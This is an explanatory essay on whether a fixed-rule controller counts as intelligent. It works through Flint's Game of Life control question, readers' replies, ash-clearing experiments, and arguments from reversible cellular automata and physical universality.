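# When Does a Simple Rule-Following System Count as Intelligent?

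## What is the question, and where does it come from?

A fixed-rule controller acts on its surroundings by rules its designer set in advance, so its response to a given current input never changes with experience. A thermostat is a simple example. It switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and it responds to a reading of 17 degrees the same way in its tenth winter as in its first. Few people would call a thermostat intelligent, but the question is harder for a fixed-rule controller that brings a whole world into a state its designer chose. One view is that control on that scale is what matters about intelligence. Another is that an intelligent system must also learn how its world works, or find regularities in it that the designer did not know about.

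The demand for learning is easy to find in general writing on AI. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable*, for instance, excludes thermostats, autopilots and factory robots from machine intelligence because such an automaton "cannot learn any new actions". A debate in 2021 made the disagreement more precise. It began on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, where Alex Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asked whether a small designed pattern could determine what happens to a very large world whose complete laws fit in a few lines.

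### The rules of Life

Conway's Game of Life, or Life for short, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state together at each step, each according to the states of the cells near it. John von Neumann devised the first cellular automaton while looking for a system that could copy itself, and his cells had 29 possible states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Cellular Automata*). The mathematician John Conway used only two, on and off. *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"* (Gardner, 1970) introduced Life to readers of *Scientific American*.

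Each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every step:

- an on cell with two or three on neighbours stays on;
- an on cell with fewer than two, or more than three, turns off;
- an off cell with exactly three on neighbours turns on, and any other off cell stays off.

Nothing is random after the first step. Three on cells in a horizontal row, with no other on cells nearby, become a column in one step and a row again in the next. The two end cells turn off because each has only one on neighbour. The middle cell has two, so it stays on, and the off cells directly above and below it turn on because each has three. Four on cells in a square never change, since each has three on neighbours. The glider, which is more useful than either pattern, is a group of five on cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

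Gliders make a computer possible because they can carry signals. A glider that arrives at a set place and time stands for a 1, and a gap in the stream stands for a 0. Larger patterns called glider guns emit gliders at regular intervals. A contribution to an undergraduate conference at Lancaster University (2022) explains how to make a NOT gate by aiming a gun across the path of the input. When an input glider collides with a glider from the gun, both vanish, so an input of 1 gives an output of 0. Where the input has a gap, the gun's glider continues and the output is 1.

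Gates of this kind, if signals can also be stored and delivered on time, are enough to compute anything that any computer can. *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes a working example that Rendell built in 2010. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of instructions, and a universal one can imitate any other whose description is on its tape. In Rendell's pattern, the instructions are stored in loops of circulating gliders. Convoys of moving patterns keep adding tape at both ends, so the machine never runs out.

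Flint shows a Life computer that adds whole numbers, but points out that it would stop working if almost any of its on cells went off at any time. Computing in Life is therefore much easier than surviving in it. Conway still thought that a large enough random grid would probably, after a long time, give rise to "intelligent, self-reproducing animals", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. Flint asked what somebody could build on purpose, rather than what might arise by luck.

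### The control question

Flint's control question is about a grid of 10^30 by 10^30 cells. A designer sets every cell in one corner, a square of 10^20 by 10^20, without seeing the rest of the grid. The remaining cells start at random. The question is whether the designer can choose a pattern for the corner that makes the whole grid look like a giant smiley face after 10^60 steps.

The corner holds one cell in every 10^20. There is plenty of time, since a glider crosses the grid from corner to corner in about 4 × 10^30 steps and the deadline allows more than 10^29 such crossings. The problem is hard because the designer must commit to a single pattern that works with nearly anything that might lie beyond its edge.

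To define "at random" exactly, we need a *prior*, a probability distribution over worlds or initial conditions, held before any observation. Here the initial conditions are the state of the grid outside the designer's corner at the first step. Flint's wording suggests the uniform prior, which gives every arrangement of cells the same probability. A two-by-two patch has 16 arrangements, so each has probability 1/16, and each cell is on with probability 1/2 regardless of the other three. Under a prior that gives probability 1/2 to "all four on" and 1/2 to "all four off", each cell is still on with probability 1/2, but seeing one cell reveals the other three.

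Readers soon showed that no pattern could succeed in every case. Richard Kennaway imagined a grid that was empty except for the designed corner and a copy of it, rotated 180 degrees, in the opposite corner. Life's rules treat all directions alike, so the grid would keep this symmetry at every later step, but a smiley face does not have it. Charlie Steiner imagined an equally powerful pattern elsewhere that pushes the grid towards a frowning face. Flint amended the question to ask for success in most surroundings. His main text sets the threshold at 99%, while an appendix suggests 1%. Either threshold allows for such failures, which Flint took to be a small minority of cases.

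Some arrangements in Life cannot arise from any earlier state, so Flint asks only for a final state close to the target. Each cell has two states, which gives 2^(10^40) possible designs for the corner and 2^(10^60) possible states of the whole grid. With the surroundings held constant, each design leads to exactly one final state, so almost all final states are also out of the designer's reach.

Flint's remedy is to choose a target with reasonably low *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine. A very short program can produce a row of a million cells that alternate on and off, by writing "on, off" half a million times. For a row filled by a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the row, because there are far fewer short programs than possible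 rows. Fewer than one row in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A smiley face of any size has low complexity because it is little more than a circle, two dots and an arc.

### Influence in place of intelligence

Flint thought the task looked very difficult but did not claim that it was impossible. He thought a plausible strategy was to build an AI in the corner. The pattern would collect information through sensors, form hypotheses about what lay outside, and act to produce the face. From this he drew the *AI hypothesis*, which is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than its initial configuration does so by "perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like". An exploding star also affects a region much larger than itself, so he added the condition that the pattern must be able to arrange matter into an arbitrary shape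 of low complexity.

If the hypothesis holds, he went on, one might define AI by its influence instead of its intelligence. An AI would be a pattern that starts small and whose initial configuration significantly affects a much larger region later. A chair or a solitary glider gun would fail this test.

He objected to intelligence as a definition because people usually measure it by what an agent does in response to what it observes. In the standard terms for this approach, a *policy* is a function from everything observed so far to the next action, and the *environment* receives the actions and returns observations, along with rewards if anyone has defined them. For a thermostat, the observations are temperatures, the actions are "on" and "off", and the environment is the room with its heater, its windows and the weather outside. A thermostat's policy uses only the latest reading. A heating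 system that stored how long the room took to warm up yesterday, and started earlier today as a result, would have a policy that also uses older observations. Some definitions of AI rest entirely on the notion of a policy. In *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies This Definition*, Dobrev (2024) defines AI as a computable policy sufficiently close to the best-performing one.

In Life it is hard to say where the policy ends and the environment begins, because a pattern that grows has no fixed edge. A glider that strikes it could be described as an observation, an injury or a spare part. Testing for influence doesn't require this boundary, because one can, in principle, run the grid forward from many different surroundings and check whether the corner determined the outcome. Flint conceded that predicting the outcome efficiently, without running the grid, might be difficult.

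The definition also covers things that few people would call AI. Richard Ngo, another commenter, observed that trees and bacteria started small and have radically reshaped the earth. Flint answered that he saw no fundamental difference in kind between trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs. Ngo replied that some of these are intelligent and some are not, and that Flint's usage was highly nonstandard. Flint stood by his usage, saying that a robot that gathered resources and reproduced as well as a bacterium does would deserve to be called AI. He added that he had almost called his claim "the life hypothesis".

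If "AI" just means a pattern with outsized influence, then the hypothesis that every such pattern is an AI is true by definition. The hypothesis has content only if perception, cognition and action mean something that one could look for in such a pattern and fail to find.

### Kosoy's objection

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, replied to Flint in a comment on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*. She did not think that a pattern able to perform Flint's task would necessarily be an AI, because in his set-up the laws of physics and the distribution of initial conditions are both "simple and known". Whoever designs the corner knows both, so they can study Life for as long as it takes, find a procedure that works against typical random surroundings, and write it into the starting pattern.

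On her account, an AI would have to reach the same sort of objective while also learning the rules of the automaton or detecting patterns in the initial conditions. As an example, she suggested filling the rest of the grid from something like the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to the outputs of shorter programs. Her comment is six sentences long and offers little defence of this criterion. She also doubted whether Life is a good choice of world, and referred readers to Scott Aaronson's discussion of physical universality. His *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* uses that term for a world in which one can carry out any transformation on any finite region by suitably arranging the cells outside it.

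Kosoy's attention to what the designer assumes fits a remark she made the following year in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). She noted that a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior and revises it in light of evidence, offers guarantees only for environments that match something in the prior. A designer who faces one known law and one known distribution can use a very narrow prior, but Kosoy's criterion calls for a system that can succeed when the range of possible worlds is wider.

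### Control, learning the rules, and detecting patterns

The debate runs together three demands that one can place on a system, and they are easier to keep apart with examples from Life.

Flint's question requires only control, which means that the system must bring a region far larger than itself into a chosen state from most initial conditions. The system may use sensing, which means responding to the present state of its surroundings. For example, a pattern is sensing when it sends out a probe, then fires one salvo of gliders if the probe hits something and a different salvo if it doesn't. If the same result always triggers the same salvo, the pattern can do this forever without learning anything.

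To see what learning the rules would add, suppose the designer does not know whether an off cell turns on only with three on neighbours or with six as well. The system could find out by locating an off cell with six on neighbours and checking it one step later. It has learned, in the sense that matters here, if this observation changes how it acts afterwards and the change improves its results in worlds it could not tell apart at the start. This is difficult in Life because the controller itself is made of cells that obey the unknown rule, so the design has to work under both candidate rules before it can test which one holds.

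Detecting patterns means finding regularities in the initial conditions, which is possible even when the rules are common knowledge. Suppose the surroundings are a single block of 100 by 100 cells repeated across the grid, and the designer does not know which block. A system that worked out the block from the first few copies could predict all the others. If it used that knowledge, it would also have learned something, though about the initial conditions rather than the rules. Under the uniform prior there are no such patterns to find, because the initial state of one cell carries no information about any other.

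Kosoy joins the last two demands with "or", so meeting either is enough. The standard in American Scientist differs because it requires new actions. A controller that identified the repeating block and then picked the right response from a list its designer supplied would meet Kosoy's criterion but arguably fail the American Scientist standard.

A system might also learn a great deal while controlling very little. Donald Hobson, another of Flint's readers, objected to the definition by influence on these grounds. He argued that one could build something very smart that does not want to affect the future much. It would leave the grid almost unchanged, so it would not be an AI by Flint's definition.

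## Could a fixed pattern take control of a random world without being intelligent?

Hobson's clever pattern barely changes the grid. Its opposite would be a pattern that takes over nearly the whole grid without learning anything. Kosoy thought such a pattern could be an answer to Flint's control question, and several other readers agreed. Nobody has built one, so the case for it rests on small experiments and design sketches.

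### How a random grid turns to ash

Under the uniform prior, half the cells start on, which is too crowded for most of them to survive. The eight neighbours of a cell have 256 possible arrangements, of which 28 have exactly two cells on and 56 have exactly three. An on cell therefore survives the first step in 84 cases out of 256, and an off cell turns on in 56 out of 256. Averaging the two, about 27% of cells are on after one step, so the number of on cells falls by nearly half.

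Activity continues in patches for a while and then dies down. A clump of cells that happens to reach a stable shape stays until something hits it. LifeWiki's *Soup*, a page in the Life community's encyclopedia, calls a random starting pattern "soup" and what it settles into "ash", which is mostly small stable and oscillating patterns. In experiments on finite grids that started with 25% to 50% of their cells on, about 2.87% of cells were on in the ash. At that density, Flint's grid would still contain nearly 3 × 10^58 on cells.

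Most ash is repetitive. According to LifeWiki, blocks (the square of four on cells), blinkers (the row of three that keeps turning) and beehives (a stable ring of six) appear in nearly all soups. For rarer objects, LifeWiki draws partly on a census that Achim Flammenkamp published in 2004, which covered 1,829,196 random grids of 2048 by 2048 cells. Those grids total about 7.7 trillion cells, and Flint's grid is more than 10^47 times larger. A controller crossing Flint's grid would mostly meet a few familiar objects, but also a great many that no census has recorded.

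### What could arise by chance

A rival controller somewhere in the random region would be a worse problem than ash. Oscar Cunningham, who replied to Flint with a summary of what Life hobbyists knew, estimated how large a pattern would arise by chance. In a random grid of A cells, a particular pattern of n cells could sit in about A different positions, and it appears at each one with probability 1/2^n. The expected number of copies is therefore A/2^n, which is at least one when n is at most log₂ A.

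Cunningham used a grid of 10^120 cells and got 398 cells, or roughly a 20 by 20 box. But Flint's grid has only 10^60 cells, and log₂ of 10^60 is about 199, which gives roughly a 14 by 14 box. Any given 14 by 14 pattern should occur about ten times in the starting grid. The odds against a given 15 by 15 pattern occurring anywhere in it are more than 50 million to one.

Cunningham concluded that no competing AI would form, because a few hundred cells are almost certainly too few to do anything smart. Flint instead estimated that if an intelligent pattern could fit into a billion cells, a random grid of 2^1,000,000,000 cells should contain one by luck. Cunningham agreed but thought the pattern would also need protection from stray gliders, perhaps a border a million cells thick with blocks scattered through it.

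The estimate is for one exact pattern, and many different patterns might make equally good rivals. But even if a rival needed only 1,000 cells to be exactly right and the others didn't matter, the expected number in Flint's grid would still be about 10^-241. The conclusion would fail only if something very small could grow into a controller by itself.

A similar calculation answers Kennaway's objection from symmetry. The grid has 5 × 10^59 pairs of opposite cells, and it looks the same after a half-turn only if the two cells in every pair match. Under the uniform prior, each pair matches with probability 1/2, so the chance that they all match is 1 in 2^(5 × 10^59). A 99% success threshold allows failure in 1% of cases, and failing on every symmetrical grid would use up almost none of that 1%.

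### Why clearing ash is the obstacle

If the grid were empty, drawing the face would be comparatively easy. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* (2022) explains that 15 gliders are enough to make anything that can be built in Life, because the distances between them can encode the instructions. Gwern, another of Flint's readers, proposed a machine that would fire gliders to place the face one pixel at a time and then wall it off. Cunningham pointed out that this proposal assumed the surroundings were empty.

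In ash, a glider soon hits something. Some collisions remove the object, but others set off a burst of activity that leaves more debris than before. Cunningham tried firing gliders slowly into a field of ash along twenty adjacent lanes. He hoped that the collisions would on average destroy more ash than they created, so that the gliders would carve a diagonal path twenty cells wide. The collisions created more ash instead, and a "stalagmite" of it grew back towards the source. A reader called JenniferRM had seen the same thing happen with glider guns.

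Earlier experiments had more success with a narrower path. A Life enthusiast called itaibn, who later joined the debate under Flint's post as itaibn0, described them in a forum thread, *Life inside the game of life*. A single stream of gliders, one every 200 steps, could cut a path just wide enough for the gliders. Lengthening the path by one cell along the diagonal took about 20 gliders, and some paths reached 10,000 cells. One glider every 1,000 steps also worked, but one every 100 or every 30 seemed not to. These were informal trials without statistical tests, and path lengths varied by hundreds of cells by chance.

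A path that narrow leaves no room to build anything. To widen it, itaibn tried firing 1,000 gliders along one lane and then 1,000 along the next. This seemed to work at first, but in January 2015 itaibn reported that further trials showed it didn't.

Even a narrow path can fail in several ways. The stream may hit an eater, a stable pattern that absorbs a glider and then recovers its own shape, so a steady stream never gets past it. The stream may also start a "crystal", a regular growth that each new glider extends towards the gun. Some collisions send a glider back slightly to one side of the path, where it blocks a stretch that was already clear. Cunningham added that ash may contain a working glider gun whose stream ends in an eater, and if a machine removes the eater, the stream will come towards the machine.

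Flint's deadline of 10^60 steps leaves enough time for slow methods, but only if many machines share the work. At 20 gliders per cell and 200 steps per glider, a path grows by one cell every 4,000 steps, so it would cross the grid in about 4 × 10^33 steps. But a single machine that cleared all 10^60 cells one at a time at that rate would need 4 × 10^63 steps. A successful design would have to start with many machines or build more as it went.

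When Cunningham replied to Flint in 2021, nobody knew how to clear ash or had shown that it was impossible. Dave Greene, an experienced Life builder, later reported very significant progress and pointed to experiments from October 2021. He said the technology "isn't entirely proven yet" but that a workable mechanism looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. The mechanism would not be foolproof, but he thought it might be reliable enough for a very slow smiley-face constructor to succeed more than 99% of the time.

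No one has built such a constructor yet. In the summer of 2026, a member of the Life forum was still looking for groups of spaceships (patterns that travel, the smallest being gliders) that would clear ash, according to a post in *Construction Challenges and Ideas*. The search turned up a reaction in which a single block absorbs two larger spaceships that arrive together. Other members built oscillators around this reaction, but it is a problem for clearing ash with that pair, because ash is full of blocks. So we still don't know whether any pattern can do what Flint asked.

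### Designs that only follow a program

Several people have sketched a controller that would need no intelligence if its parts could be built. Gurkenglas, in the discussion under Flint's post, started from a wall that protects everything on one side from anything on the other. The plan has four steps:

1. Surround the designer's corner with walls and wait 10^40 steps for the chaos outside to die down.
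2. Send out ships that cover everything in gliders, which stirs the ash up again, and let it settle. Do this 10^10 times, with a wait of 10^40 steps each time.
3. Send out ships with sensors to identify each remaining object and dismantle it.
4. Draw the face on the empty grid.

The waiting adds up to about 10^50 steps, a tiny fraction of the time allowed. Gurkenglas described the design as "a bundle of programmed responses", closer to the AI in an ordinary video game than to a general intelligence.

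Each of the first three steps has a weak point. Nobody in the discussion could name a wall that would work, and one reader doubted that anything could hold back dense noise. Soups with quite different starting densities settle into ash of about the same density, so stirring up the ash with gliders might only produce more of the same, whereas Gurkenglas expected each round of gliders to leave the grid more orderly. Cunningham warned that a sensor probe that hits something unexpected creates more chaos to clear up.

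A reader called chasmani raised a more general difficulty with sensing, arguing that a machine in Life could not detect an approaching glider in time to build a defence because information about the glider travels no faster than the glider itself. Flint answered that signals in a brain are also much slower than light, yet brains learn about their surroundings from large numbers of photons without having to block each one. He thought people imagine machines in Life that are too small, and that a computer made from a few atoms would be just as vulnerable to a single photon.

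A participant in *Life inside the game of life* had already worked out how a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself, could sense and clear ash at the same time. The machine first cuts a path through the ash to a building site. Then it sets off a small "spark" of activity next to every location that has to be empty. If the location is empty, the reaction sends a glider back to the machine on schedule. If the glider doesn't arrive, something was in the way, so the machine goes back to cutting the path and tests the whole site again.

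This machine senses but does not learn, since nothing from one site changes how it treats the next.

The replicator also doesn't need to recognize rare objects. If a spark hits something unusual and causes an explosion, the debris will probably be common ash, which the spark can handle on the next attempt. The design works if the sparks remove more than the explosions add, but its inventor was not optimistic about that. The explosions might continue indefinitely, and the replicator would never make progress. A particular arrangement of ash could also return a false glider, causing the machine to start building on a site that was not clear.

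A population of replicators can grow despite some failures of this kind. Suppose a failed attempt destroys the machine and a successful one leaves two. With a success rate of p, each attempt leaves 2p machines on average, so the population grows if p is above one half. For Flint's task, the population must also clear up after its failures and finish the face. If one uncorrected mistake could ruin everything, a system that worked through the grid in areas of a million cells would have to fail in fewer than one area in 10^56 to reach 99%, and no plausible machine is that accurate. Success therefore depends heavily on whether later attempts can repair the damage from earlier ones, and a fixed program can include repairs.

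Lionel Levine, another reader who thought the task possible without AI, proposed an "infectious Turing machine". He began with an easier problem, in which a short program on a small part of a Turing machine's tape has to draw a large smiley face on the rest. The program can do this whatever the rest of the tape contains, because the machine can overwrite each symbol as it reaches it. Levine said that errors make the problem harder in Life. Debris in Life can damage the machine that is erasing it, unlike the old symbols on a tape. His example shows that a system can impose order on an arbitrarily messy world without any information about the mess, provided that it can erase things safely.

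Richard Ngo thought Flint had performed a "sleight of hand". Flint says random surroundings make control hard and treats an AI as a plausible way to overcome them. But the same surroundings make it hard to keep an AI running. Ngo argued that anyone who can build an AI that survives can probably build a much simpler system that draws the face. Flint replied that the hard part of building an AI in Life is surely writing the software. This doesn't answer Ngo, because an AI in Life needs both the software and a body that survives, and a simpler controller might need only the body.

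### Inner and outer intelligence

itaibn0 gave the fullest defence of the idea that an unintelligent pattern could take control, comparing Flint's task to building a rocket to hit a target. A random grid is statistically much the same everywhere, and almost all of it should settle into stable and repeating debris. If there is a way to clear that debris, the same strategy will work across the whole grid. Finding the strategy may take a great deal of intelligence, but the designer can then build it into the starting pattern, as Kosoy also argued.

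Flint replied that matter and energy are also spread roughly evenly through our universe. Even so, he said, a small device that gradually rearranged it into a chosen pattern would seem to require something like an AI. If an unintelligent pattern could do the equivalent in Life, he wanted to know what made our physics different. If an unintelligent machine could do it in our universe too, he would rather study such machines than AI, because he cares about intelligence for its ability to direct the future. But he did not believe anything unintelligent could direct our universe's future.

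In response, itaibn0 distinguished *inner intelligence*, which an object shows in how it behaves in new situations, from *outer intelligence*, which is needed to design the object. A mousetrap takes some cleverness to invent but has almost none of its own. On itaibn0's reading, the AI hypothesis is about inner intelligence, whereas the difficulty of designing a controller for Life is evidence only about outer intelligence.

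The distinction also explains why intelligence would still matter if simple controllers were possible. A pattern may exist mathematically even if nobody ever finds it among the 2^(10^40) possible designs for Flint's corner. Something has to select that design, and itaibn0 was willing to count natural selection as a kind of intelligent designer for this purpose.

According to itaibn0, our universe is uniform only at the largest scales. At smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with such different things. A random Life grid, by contrast, has small objects and a uniform average over large areas, but apparently nothing in between, so a short list of strategies might be enough to control it. For our own universe, itaibn0 expected the control problem to take less inner intelligence than a human has, as long as life elsewhere is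 rare.

This argument is stronger for Life than for our universe. Rare objects in ash do not defeat it, because a controller can treat them all as "something unexpected" and try again, as the spark-testing machine does. A rare structure that grows or resists the controller could defeat it, and itaibn0 allowed that there might be patterns much more common than life that would make the grid more varied. For our universe, the claim about less-than-human intelligence is a guess, because nobody in the exchange described a machine with only a short list of responses that could cross between stars and use whatever it found there.

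Controlling a world that already contains intelligent beings would take more intelligence, but itaibn0 doubted that control would measure even that extra intelligence well, and used chess ratings to explain why. A player rated about 300 points above an opponent can beat that opponent consistently (under the standard rating formula, the stronger player should score about 85%). Suppose the surroundings contain opponents rated 2000, and a controller needs a rating of 2300 to defeat them. Then the opponents account for the first 2000 points, and the task of control adds only 300. Without opponents, the task might require very little intelligence.

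Flint also asked why anyone would call the losing side more intelligent when the other side reliably defeats it. itaibn0 answered by distinguishing narrow ability from general ability. A particular formation of gliders might be unusually good at breaking through barriers, and the only way to find it might be to try an enormous number of formations. A controller with this formation built in could win every battle but be worse at everything else than the systems it defeats.

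Flint's question still has some merit, because victory over varied and inventive opponents would be good evidence of general ability. A fixed response works against such opponents only until they learn to counter it. But the control question is about random ash, which does not adapt to counter a fixed response.

Ngo's point about trees and bacteria also concerns inner intelligence, although he did not use the term. Flint grouped them with future AIs because he classified things by their influence. His category excludes rocks, armchairs, microwave ovens, the Mars rover Opportunity and the self-driving cars of the time, because none of them starts small and goes on to reshape a large region. He thought that trees and bacteria would have spread further if planets were closer together and more powerful things, such as humans, were not nearby. This grouping, which includes bacteria but not cars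 that recognize pedestrians, may be useful for classifying things by their effects, but we learn little from it about inner intelligence.

### Robustness and retargetability

Another approach is to describe what a controller achieves without deciding whether it is intelligent. In 2020 Flint defined an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any state in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a bowl is a simple example, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the bowl and returns there after a push. The definition covers the whole system, both ball and bowl, so nobody has to decide which part is the agent.

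Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar applied this idea to Life. They place a pattern on a board, fill in the cells around it, and let the rules run. The line between the pattern and its surroundings matters only at the first step, so a pattern that later grows, moves or breaks up causes no difficulty. Two properties then describe what the pattern can do:

- *Robustness* means that the board still reaches the target when the surroundings change. The wider the range of surroundings in which this happens, the more robust the pattern is.
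- *Retargetability* means that a small change to the pattern produces another optimizing system with a different target.

An eater is robust in a small way when the only other objects on the board are gliders on course to be absorbed. It can end up alone however many gliders there are, as long as they arrive far enough apart. But no obvious small change would make it pursue a different goal. A machine that cleared ash and then drew a face from stored instructions would be robust and could also be given a different goal with a small change, since changing the instructions would change the picture.

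The definitions can count too many patterns as optimizing systems. Krakovna and Kumar noticed that if an empty board counts, then so does every finite pattern. An empty board has some robustness because a few isolated on cells added to it die at once and leave it empty again. Isolated cells added far away from any finite pattern die in the same way, so that pattern has the same robustness. A reader suggested that this was acceptable as long as one could separate systems that have no effect on each other. For example, two planets in a distant star system might collide whatever people do on Earth, so the collision would not be credited to those people.

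Neither property requires learning, so a fixed-rule controller can have both to a high degree. Even a thermostat has both to a modest degree, since it keeps a room near 20 degrees in many kinds of weather and turning the dial gives it a new target. Flint's own requirement, that a controller be able to arrange matter into any simple shape, is close to requiring retargetability on a very large scale. A programmable machine could meet it without ever changing how it responds to ash.

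Learning becomes relevant when the pattern has to handle a wider range of surroundings. A cleaner designed for ordinary ash may work on almost every grid drawn from the uniform prior, yet fail on a grid full of some object that its fixed responses only cause to multiply. A designer who knew about the object could add a response for it. Otherwise, the cleaner would have to discover during the run that its usual response was making things worse, and then change it.

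## Does the answer depend on the laws of the world?

All the designs for a controller in Life include a step that clears debris. Life's rules at least allow this, because they can destroy information. Once an isolated on cell has turned off, nobody can tell from the empty patch that anything was there.

This never happens in a *reversible* world, where every state has exactly one possible predecessor. Someone who knew the complete present state could therefore work out the entire past. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted in a comment on Flint's post that our physics is reversible and Life is not. He argued that Flint's task "must be impossible on average" in a reversible world. A controller could succeed only if its surroundings were favorable, for example mostly empty.

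### Counting end states

Christiano did not spell out a proof, but counting the possible states gives one. A reversible world of eight cells whose starting values are all unknown has 2^8 = 256 possible starting states. No two of them can lead to the same end state, because that end state would then have two different pasts, so after any number of steps the 256 starting states have led to 256 different end states.

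Suppose the goal is for four particular cells to be off. The other four cells have 16 arrangements, so 16 end states meet the goal, and at most 16 starting states can lead to them. Under the uniform prior, the chance of success is at most 16/256, or 6.25%, however long the system runs.

A designer can improve the odds by adding cells whose starting state is known. If the designer adds four cells that always start off and may end in any state, there are still only 256 possible starts, but 256 end states now meet the goal instead of 16, which is enough that every start could succeed. The uncertainty can move from the four cells that matter to the four added ones. In general, adding k such cells can multiply the chance of success by at most 2^k.

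Flint's corner has far too few cells for this to help. Suppose a reversible automaton ran on his grid, and a face counted as close enough with up to 1% of its cells wrong. About 2^(0.08 × 10^60) end states would qualify, but the cells outside the corner could start in 2^(10^60 − 10^40) ways. Whatever pattern the corner held, the chance of success would be below 1 in 2^(9 × 10^59).

This argument doesn't apply to Life because different starting states can lead to the same later state. If Flint's grid settles to the usual ash density of 2.87%, it can end in only about 2^(0.19 × 10^60) states, compared with 2^(10^60) possible starting states. Most of the initial disorder therefore disappears before any controller has to deal with it.

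That doesn't prove that a controller can remove the rest. JenniferRM suspected that a device for clearing ash would need to be given information about the particular ash in front of it, and that some version of the second law of thermodynamics would determine how much. Alex Altair replied that entropy, roughly the amount of disorder, can fall everywhere at once in Life because the rules aren't reversible, and took this as a good reason to think an ash-clearing machine is possible. The counting argument supports Altair insofar as it removes one proof of impossibility, but only a working design would settle the question.

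### Critters and the need for order

When Flint asked for an automaton closer to real physics, Oscar Cunningham suggested Critters, which Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus had described in 1987. Critters divides the grid into blocks of two by two cells and updates each block separately:

- a block with exactly two on cells stays as it is;
- in a block with no on cells, one or four, every cell switches;
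- in a block with three on cells, every cell switches and the block then turns through 180 degrees.

At the next step the dividing lines move one cell diagonally, so each new block takes one cell from each of four old blocks. The rules never turn two of the 16 possible blocks into the same block, so one can always work backwards.

If every cell in Critters starts in a random state, the grid stays just as random at every later step, and no ash forms. A small random patch in a large empty region behaves more like Life. Gliders escape from the patch, travel through the empty space and collide.

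Two gliders can destroy each other completely in Life, but gliders in Critters cannot all vanish in a collision. Suppose they left only debris that stayed in one place. The debris would have a limited number of possible states, so it would eventually repeat itself. If the system were then run backwards, the debris would repeat the same cycle forever and never release the gliders that had made it. At least one glider must therefore leave every collision. The NOT gate described earlier would not work in Critters without some way to carry away what its collisions leave behind.

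A finite pattern in Critters also has the same number of on cells after every even number of steps, so it cannot include a gun that fires gliders forever. Critters can still support universal computation if a designer arranges the collisions. But as Cunningham observed, a self-replicating machine in Critters would need a supply of on cells from outside to build its copies.

A reader called Ben made the same point about our universe. To bring an unknown part of the world into a known state, an AI has to let something it knew become disordered. It needs fuel, meaning an orderly supply it can use up. It may find fuel around it, but it usually can't use the same matter as both fuel and building material.

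A reversible world can produce large structures from small beginnings when the surroundings are orderly. Margolus's *Crystalline Computation* describes a three-dimensional automaton, 512 cells along each side, that started with a small random block in otherwise empty space. After about 5,000 steps, it had formed a large ball whose overall shape then stayed the same. The individual cells had to keep changing, because otherwise running the automaton backwards could not show when the ball should break up. No controller planned the ball. Like the exploding star, it is a case that Flint's condition about arbitrary shapes is meant to exclude.

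*Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* (Janzing, 2010) proposes a starting state with a built-in supply of order. Half the cells are random, like a hot region, and the other half are all off, like a cold one. Interesting structure can begin only where the two meet. Janzing compares this with life on Earth, which also depends on differences in temperature.

### Physical universality

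Janzing's main question was whether a world could allow complete control over any finite part of itself. He called an automaton *physically universal* if, for any finite region and any function f from its possible contents to new contents, there is some way to set all the cells outside the region, and some number of steps t, such that any contents c become f(c) after t steps. The outside cells may depend on f but not on c.

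Here the surroundings are designed and the finite region is unknown, which is the reverse of Flint's set-up. The counting argument doesn't rule out a design that clears the region, because the information in it can move into the surroundings, which have unlimited room.

Aaronson gives a simple reason why Life fails the test. If a square of 1000 by 1000 cells has a single on cell deep inside it, that cell turns off at once, before any effect from it can reach the edge, so no machine outside could discover that it had been there. A physically universal automaton must therefore be reversible. But reversibility is not enough, because some reversible automata allow impenetrable walls, and no outside machine could find out whether a particle was moving inside a sealed box.

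Luke Schaeffer (2014), then a doctoral student in Aaronson's group, built the first automaton proved to be physically universal. Like Critters, it works on two-by-two blocks. Schaeffer treats "on" cells as particles that move diagonally. Particles pass straight through each other unless exactly three meet in a block. In that case, two meet head-on and the third, crossing their path, turns back. One particle's presence can therefore determine whether another turns back, and Schaeffer used this to make logic gates.

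His method for transforming an unknown square has four stages:

1. The particles in the square leave it. If nothing interferes, they are all gone within as many steps as the square is cells wide, and they travel outwards in four groups.
2. Particles that the designer placed outside redirect these groups into a column, where a particle stands for 1 and a gap for 0.
3. Further collisions carry out a computation on the column. It recovers the original contents of the square, applies the chosen function, and works out which four groups of particles would produce the result if they met in the square.
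4. The machine sends those four groups back.

Schaeffer estimated that a simple transformation of a 10 by 10 square would take about 50,000 steps. The same machine would work for all 2^100 possible contents, so the designer does not need a prior over them. The machine senses the contents, since what it sends back depends on what came out, but it doesn't learn. A fixed-rule controller can therefore completely control an unknown region, provided that the designer knows everything outside the region. However, Aaronson called the construction "wildly sensitive to the tiniest amount of noise".

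Such complete control also limits what a pattern can protect. Janzing proved that in a physically universal automaton, no finite pattern can put a region into a chosen state and keep it there forever against unknown surroundings. This is because physical universality requires that some arrangement of more distant cells can change both the region and the pattern protecting it.

In *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, Janzing and Wocjan (2017) illustrate the opposite choice by adding an indestructible "brick" to Life. A blinker inside a ring of bricks keeps flashing whatever happens outside. Gurkenglas's controller needed such a wall, but a world with indestructible walls cannot be physically universal.

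Janzing and Wocjan measure how difficult control is by counting the surrounding cells a designer has to set. They include cells that must be off, because the designer has to make sure those are empty. In Schaeffer's automaton, making one cell switch n times requires a device at least n cells across, so longer-lasting control requires a larger ordered region.

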